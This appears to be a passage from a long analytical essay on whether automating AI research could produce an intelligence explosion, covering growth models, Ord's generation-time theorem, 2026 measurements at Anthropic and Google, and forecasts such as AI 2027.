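- λ measures how well their efforts add up. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount every year, so technology grows in a straight line.

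With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so there is no explosion. Jones attributed the exponential growth of real economies to growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

AI changes what L depends on. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of its software, meaning how many AI researchers a given computer can run. With an amount C of computing power, the workforce is then L = CA. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

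dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the power law again with r = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of software doubles the workforce, which multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, but the next doubling is also 2^β times harder, so the loop speeds up only if the first effect is larger.

In this equation, A is the number of workers, regardless of their intelligence. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also put some of their effort into making their successors more intelligent.

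Papers that try to measure this often report the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort, and confusingly call it r as well. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, so either can be used to tell whether growth explodes, but they are different quantities. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the returns are 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

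### Estimating the returns

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional model is attractive partly because researchers can estimate the returns before AI automates anything, by comparing the past growth of software with that of research effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the comparison for Forethought in 2025. They imagined that software takes a month to double when AI first takes over all the research. If the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last (41 days, then 55, 74 and 100), and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year before slowing further. If the returns are 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next few take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 81 days in total, including the first month.

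The evidence Eth and Davidson found puts the returns around the threshold. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. They then raised their guess for AI to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training and most gains in what models can do. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power to experiment with every year, and a software-only loop would not. They put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened to prevent it.

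Each upward adjustment could double the estimate, and the correction for hardware halves it. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends more on the authors' judgement about what the data omit than on the data.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis from software alone to several connected research sectors, so that better software can speed up chip research and better chips can speed up software research. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automated all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation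 did not change the result, provided that automation of the rest advanced fast enough.

### The September 2026 report

On 28 September 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report by 22 researchers. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who all wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The report defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which does not require anything to become infinite.

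It gives figures from Anthropic on how much research AI already does. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These figures show how quickly people are handing over the work, but they are weak evidence about the returns, because a company could automate all its research and still find each improvement much harder than the last.

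Chan and colleagues also estimated how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. If so, research could speed up considerably before the feedback loop had completed one cycle.

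For the loop itself, the report uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Averaging across the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so

dA/dt = cA^1.39

where c is a constant. The growth rate of software then rises with A^0.39. Each doubling raises it by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months through software improvements alone. Starting from there, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time software is 512 times better and improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

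The same arithmetic puts the singularity at about 19 months. The infinitely many remaining doublings would have to fit into the seven weeks or so after the ninth. Chan and colleagues write that such models break down where they imply "infinite progress in finite time", because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

The first 17 months are also less certain than they look. The 90 per cent ranges for returns in the three fields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published in a field, which could bias the result either way.

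The value of λ is also suspicious. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, while Jones's theory keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers get in one another's way. A likely explanation is one that the report itself raises as a source of bias: computing power grew alongside the workforce, so the estimates may credit people with progress that came from their computers. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the exponent would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. (A new fit with λ held at 1 would probably change β as well, so 0.99 is not a rival estimate. It does show how little the result can bear.)

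Some omissions have the opposite effect. The estimates leave out most improvements made after the main training run, and a small gain in ability might be worth more than a large number of extra mediocre researchers. But Davidson wrote or co-wrote the Forethought paper, the network model and the September report, and Eth co-wrote two of them, so they are not three independent findings.

### How strong the loop is now

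All of these estimates assume that AI does the whole job. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

Their method uses elasticities to trace how an improvement in AI leads to further improvements. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1 per cent. Suppose that making algorithms 1 per cent better makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that making AI 1 per cent more capable speeds up algorithm research by 1.6 per cent. Multiplying these two elasticities gives 0.8. If existing knowledge also has a direct effect of 0.1 on new discoveries, the total is 0.9, and progress slows down unless somebody adds more people or computers.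 If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that the 1.6 rises to 2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself. The total is the exponent r of the power law, measured at a particular moment.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on a common index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 per cent. The condition therefore did not yet hold, although they found ample evidence that the figure was rising. Returns could still exceed 1 after full automation, because people and the tasks they still perform hold the loop back now.

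One paper defines an intelligence explosion as capability that goes to infinity in finite time, a much stricter definition than the one in the Cambridge report, published the same month. Ten years of progress in one year would meet the Cambridge report's definition but not the stricter one, because capability would still be finite. Readers of both could easily mistake this difference in definition for a disagreement about the future.

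### The blow-up integral

In August 2026 Ord asked which of the conclusions about infinity come from the power law and which would survive a different equation. Replace kA^r with any function of capability, so that

dA/dt = f(A)

At capability A, a tiny gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. Adding up the times for every gain from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

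t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Capability reaches infinity on that date if this sum is finite, and never does if it is infinite. The growth rate f(A) must also stay above zero at every level of capability, since a system that stalls at some level never passes it.

For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the doublings take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to exactly one year. For f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 years, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time.

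Under f(A) = A log A, the equation Kurzweil preferred in his 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, each squaring of A takes 0.69 years. A therefore grows faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time, because that would take infinitely many squarings. This is Felten's second point in mathematical form. Ord thinks such an equation could arise naturally. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, the group's total contribution is proportional to A log A.

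A small change to the growth equation can determine whether it produces a singularity. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives even faster growth, a triple exponential, but still no singularity. Changing A log A to A(log A)² does give one. A small amount of duplicated work, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, could therefore move growth across the boundary. Judged by the equations alone, the zone between exponential growth and a singularity would be little more than a curiosity.

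Growth that ends in a singularity also doesn't have to look explosive until near the end. If f(A) = e^A and A starts at zero, A becomes infinite after exactly one year, but half a minute before that it is still only about 14.

### Growth in steps

All these equations assume that each improvement immediately contributes to further improvement. A real AI company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord compares this delay to the one in audio feedback, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the howl gets louder in steps.

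Take dA/dt = A² again, which starts at 1 and is infinite after one year. Now let the improvement arrive in steps of one year, each of which adds A². The values are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, …

The next value is over 3 million, and the number of digits roughly doubles every year after that. But each value is the sum of a finite number and its square, so it is also finite. There are only finitely many steps before any date, so the sequence never reaches infinity.

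Shorter steps bring the growth closer to the smooth curve, but A still stays finite. If A gains a twelfth of its square every month, it reaches about 6.9 after a year, when the smooth curve becomes infinite. Six months later it is about 5.9 million. The absence of a true singularity would hardly reassure anyone living through such growth.

Ord's analysis centres on the generation time, the length of each step of self-improvement. If this time is fixed, or has a minimum, there is no singularity, however much progress each step makes. Reaching infinity by a certain date requires infinitely many steps, which can fit into the time available only if they keep getting shorter quickly enough.

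His theorem states exactly what is needed. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the successive generation times, capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

1. the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
2. capability grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

He names the first requirement after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can finish infinitely many stages of a race. If the sum of the times is infinite, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the sum is finite and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many steps happen before one particular date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

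Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on add up to two years, so they satisfy the first requirement. Solomonoff's artificial researchers, whose speed doubles with every round, work this way. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on do not satisfy it, because their sum grows without limit even though they also shrink towards zero. A thousand such steps take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4.

If the steps shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however much progress each step makes. Ord shows this with two processes. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process has a singularity, even though it makes much less progress per step.

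If both processes start from A = 1, the first produces a number with 620 digits after two years and a month. The second takes about a hundred years to reach infinity, and a year before it does, A is still only about 460. Ord accepts that a classification based on what happens at infinity may not apply to a finite world. The theorem determines whether a model contains a singularity, but not whether the growth in it would be dangerous.

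It also corrects Felten's definition. A doubling time that shrinks to zero is necessary for a singularity but not sufficient. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, with each generation taking a year, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.6, then 4.3, then 2.2, and continues towards zero, but the value remains finite in every generation.

### Whether the loop can keep getting shorter

Eth and Davidson considered how training runs might shrink. If the first run after full automation takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take 20 months in total. At 75 per cent, it would take eight months. But a company that uses its efficiency gains to shorten runs has less left to improve its systems. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

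Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops can already take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that feeds it tasks and tools. But such a loop improves only a small part of the system, and its gains probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much they would slow an intelligence explosion.

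So Ord's result leaves the forecasts of very fast progress mostly intact but removes the infinity from them. In the smooth equations, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity was a thin zone between two regimes. It becomes the normal case once the self-improvement loop takes time.

### Infinity on one scale and 100 per cent on another

The same growth can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. A chess program that gains 50 points a year on the usual Elo scale gains 33 per cent a year in strength, if strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other.

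Singularities are more robust, because taking a logarithm does not remove them. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other does too.

Some natural measures of AI differ. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. Its average number of tasks per failure is 1 divided by its failure rate.

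| Month | Accuracy | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 7.5 | 97.5% | 40 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column is the hyperbola 100/(10 − t), which has a singularity at month 10. The middle column is a straight line that stops at full marks. A system can stop making mistakes on a certain kind of task, so nothing impossible happens at month 10. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning that it comes from the way something is measured. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had one at the horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was not a real break in space.

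METR's time horizon, one of the most quoted measures of AI progress, has this weakness. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Chan and colleagues note that it has doubled about every three months since 2024, and extend the trend to suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would show only that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems.

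He gives a similar warning about the efficiency of software, which is what A usually means in the economic models. Recent AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Even unlimited efficiency might not produce good judgement in fields where nobody can score the results reliably, so efficiency could reach a singularity without making a system better than people at everything.

### What a measurement today can show

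In the power-law model, r is constant, so one good measurement of it is enough to predict whether a singularity will occur, which requires r above 1, and when. Without the power law, the blow-up integral depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, including levels that no system has reached. Weak growth over one range can be followed by stronger growth over another. Researchers therefore cannot confirm or rule out a singularity from returns observed over a limited range, however precise their measurements.

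Suppose that capability, A, grows at a rate of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, which grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. Under the power law, by contrast, a rising growth rate means that A follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite on a particular date.

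Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. The calculation by Cunningham and his colleagues is useful as evidence of this kind, and they claim no more for it because they expect the elasticities to change. Ord adds that outcomes are extremely sensitive near the boundary, while measurements of intelligence are rough. With ranges as wide as those in the Cambridge report, nobody can say confidently which side of the boundary AI research is on. He suggests that companies report their generation times for each kind of training, which they can measure in calendar time without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

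### A fast exponential, then a plateau

Ord considers one trajectory quite plausible. It assumes that each pass through the loop improves AI by a constant percentage, and that the loop can get much shorter but has a minimum length.

At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a rate set by their pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each cycle of improvement gets shorter, so the growth rate rises and capability grows faster than exponentially. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

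For example, if each loop makes AI 20 per cent better and takes three months, capability roughly doubles in a year. If automation cuts the loop to a week and no further, capability grows about 13,000-fold in a year. Growth is super-exponential only while the loop is getting shorter. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to that period would wrongly predict that capability becomes infinite, because the loop never takes less than a week.

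The ceiling might be well below the best mind that physics allows. Silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could limit growth, or the system could become too complicated to improve. Explosions that started from different systems could therefore end at quite different levels, and an AI that had been through one would not necessarily be perfectly rational or know everything.

Ord does not think any of this makes self-improvement safe. Suppose AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, so that progress followed the old curve at ten times the speed, A(10t) in place of A(t). This would not require returns above 1 or a generation time that kept shrinking. But each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new system. A company six months ahead of its nearest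 rival would have a lead equal to what used to be five years of work.

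## Whether a takeoff could be forecast or recognised

Even if the growth equation in the Cambridge report were exactly right, nobody could calculate the date of its singularity. The equation treats progress as smooth, but researchers make separate discoveries at times they cannot predict. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published in October 2026, adds this randomness to the equation.

In its model, each improvement arrives after a random wait and multiplies capability by a fixed factor. The average wait gets shorter as capability rises, at the rate the Cambridge equation implies. A singularity still happens only if the returns to research exceed 1, but the model gives a range of possible dates instead of a single date. The width of that range depends on the size of the improvements.

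| Gain from each improvement | Average time to the singularity | Range covering 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

Progress is easier to forecast when it comes from hundreds of small improvements, because early and late arrivals cancel out. If it depends on a few large ones, a single late discovery can delay everything after it.

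As the singularity approaches, the error in a forecast of its date shrinks in calendar time but stays just as large relative to the time remaining, even if the forecaster knows every constant in the model. If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left is always about 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and the 90 per cent range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. The singularity is therefore probably two to seven months away when the expected wait is a month, and two to seven weeks away when it is a week.

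To be 95 per cent sure of finishing a year's preparation in time, a government would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. In the Cambridge calculation, the government starts at 4.5 months, when there is already a 14 per cent chance that less than a year remains.

Not knowing the returns makes the timing much harder to forecast. The paper took one of the published ranges, from about 0.7 to 2.1, and chose a distribution to match it, which gave a 74 per cent chance that the returns exceed 1. If they do, the median wait for a singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because a singularity can take almost any length of time to arrive when returns are only just above 1.

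The paper also finds that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research removes the singularity, however high the returns. This agrees with Ord's result about generation times. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold improvement about six months later, and a trillionfold improvement about six months after that. A forecaster could then predict when AI would pass a given level, but not the date of a singularity, because none would occur.

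### How much warning an observer would get

An observer who cannot predict a takeoff might still notice one early. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. It generously assumes that the observer sees every improvement arrive, knows the normal rate, and knows how much each improvement would speed up the next one if growth were accelerating.

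The smaller that speed-up, the more improvements the observer needs, but not proportionally more. If the speed-up per improvement were a thousandth of the size, the observer would need about a hundred times as many, because the speed-ups accumulate and make later waits more informative than early ones.

Suppose each improvement doubles capability and shortens the next wait by 24 per cent on average. To keep the chance of a mistake in either direction below 5 per cent, the observer needs to see nine improvements. These take 17.3 months on average, which leaves about seven weeks before the singularity. If each improvement instead adds just 1 per cent to capability, the observer needs to see 130 of them, but they arrive within about 6.6 months and leave ten months of warning. A takeoff made of many small steps is therefore much easier to recognise in time than one made of a few large ones.

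A real observer knows less than the ideal one, because they see product releases rather than every useful idea, and there is no agreed normal rate. METR's time horizon for AI tasks rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to figures collected by Understanding AI. That is between ten and eleven doublings, only slightly more than the ideal observer would need, and the measurements are noisy.

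The paper warns that its numbers are not forecasts of AI development. It leaves out limits on computing power and data, and the size of an "improvement" does not correspond directly to anything measurable. It also warns against reading too much into figures that companies can easily collect. For example, OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday in August 2026, but that figure does not measure how much useful research the agents did.

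### Signs in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming singularity in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he modelled an economy in which growth explodes if computers and software can replace other inputs easily enough, and derived seven tests for such signs.

One test concerns demand, and asks much the same question as Quiggin did about elasticity: as computing gets cheaper, do people spend a growing share of their money on it? The other six concern production:

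- whether productivity growth is accelerating
- whether wages are growing faster
- whether the owners of capital receive a growing share of national income
- whether capital is growing ever faster relative to output
- whether the prices of capital goods are falling ever faster
- whether information technology makes up a growing share of all capital

The economy passed two of Nordhaus's seven tests. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of capital. Both were rising so slowly that Nordhaus put the singularity about a century away even on those two measures.

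His results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way before the current generation of AI. They would be less useful as a warning, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and a takeoff inside one company could be nearly over before it affected national productivity. Christiano's test, which uses the doubling time of world output, has the same weakness.

Economic figures can also wrongly suggest that a takeoff has begun. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This looks super-exponential, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. When two companies grow at different steady rates, the growth rate of their combined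 revenue rises towards that of the faster company, but never exceeds it. If one starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other starts at 1 and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A different worry was that particular abilities might appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, on which small language models scored no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

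A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers had marked the tests. A test might, for example, give a mark for a ten-digit answer only if all ten digits are right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
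| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that steadily improves at predicting each digit of a sum can seem to learn nothing for a long time and then master the task quickly, if the test counts only fully correct answers. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two harsh scoring rules. With gentler rules, the jumps they examined mostly became smooth curves. They also made image-recognition networks show "emergence" by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

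Later work supports a position between the two. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's average error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when performance is measured on a smooth scale. So the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that researchers can sometimes predict a jump by giving smaller models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear earlier. Their method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power, about a year's growth in the largest training runs at the time.

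The critics were right that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. But a score that gives no credit for partial success is sometimes the one that matters. For example, a ten-step cyberattack usually fails if one step goes wrong. Forecasters can extrapolate from smooth underlying progress, but only if someone measured it before the score jumped.

By 2026 evaluators had a more basic problem, because AI systems were becoming too capable for the existing tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that of the 170 tasks behind METR's graph, 66 took people no more than 30 seconds and only seven took at least eight hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

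### Two companies in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to find out whether AI progress has sped up. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, studied internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and staffing figures, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment.

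The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year would bring about as much progress as two years did earlier. After also considering the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

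The index result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

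The cause of the acceleration is even less certain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

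Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. METR also noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

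By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own AI progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Decrypt summarised the findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

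Both findings can be true. They concern different companies, which measured themselves with different indexes, started from different baselines and may use AI differently. If one company kept gaining 15 points a year on some index while another rose from 8 to 15, the first would report no change and the second would report that its progress had nearly doubled, even though both were now improving at the same pace. METR warned that its estimate could have been inflated by Anthropic's relatively slow earlier growth. A speed-up of 1.1, at the bottom of METR's range, would also be hard for any company to distinguish from no speed-up.

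Google's position became less clear in November. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been using the term for any help AI gives in building new models. Such help could be very useful to a company without changing its overall rate of progress much.

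Anthropic's own policy shows how awkward it is to decide when a threshold has been crossed. One of its thresholds is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

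Staff surveys are not much help either. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on one, citing its small sample and the way the company framed the questions. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in October, in which Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

### Forecasts and their revisions

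The best-known forecast of a takeoff is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, then takes over AI research, and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Because it gave dates and scores, readers could check it early.

The *AI 2027* forecast at first seemed too fast. In a forum thread started by tdko in the summer of 2025, a commenter noted that the best system scored 75 per cent on a standard coding test, while *AI 2027* required 85 per cent by the end of that month. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's group published a successor, the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than *AI 2027* had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

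Evidence from 2026 instead pointed to faster progress. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that an AI model scored 93.9 per cent on that coding test in the spring. METR then found a large speed-up well before full automation, an effect that had been revised downwards in the new forecasting model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the doubled pace several months earlier than the original *AI 2027* story did. The rest of the story may still not happen on time, since its later stages depend on AI that can do research without people.

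Researchers at the AI companies were generally more inclined than academics to expect explosive growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own, but they disagreed about the timing and what would happen afterwards.

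The sample is not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Their definition of an intelligence explosion may also have caused some confusion. It describes AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth", but gains that get larger and come faster each time produce faster-than-exponential growth.

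One of their findings bears on whether outsiders would recognise a takeoff. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI capable of research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. By late 2026, the expectation of internal use had partly come true. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise having progressed at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation untenable and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

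Using only public evidence, Clark forecast in the spring of 2026 a better than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. In one task he cites, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic's systems achieved a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. On a harder test, training small models to do well on benchmarks, the best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for human teams. Clark concedes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks most AI research is patient engineering that doesn't need them.

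Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, drew the most dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If overall progress has doubled and computing power has not grown faster, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast.
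2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work, since the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the current figure must be higher, perhaps ten times.

If this keeps compounding, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

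Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to the staff's guess of 12. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the polls were casual and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, the work must rise about sixfold if researchers and computers matter equally, but only fourfold if researchers account for two thirds of the result. The extrapolation also depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, and one year of data from one company is weak evidence that it will.

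Other attempts to measure the speed-up have similar problems. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to infer it from the growth in Anthropic's output of code. If coding once took half of researchers' time and the rest of their work could not go faster, their useful output of code could at most double, so a much larger rise suggests that other work has sped up too. But this inference holds only if little of the new code is wasted. If code is easier to produce, people might test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

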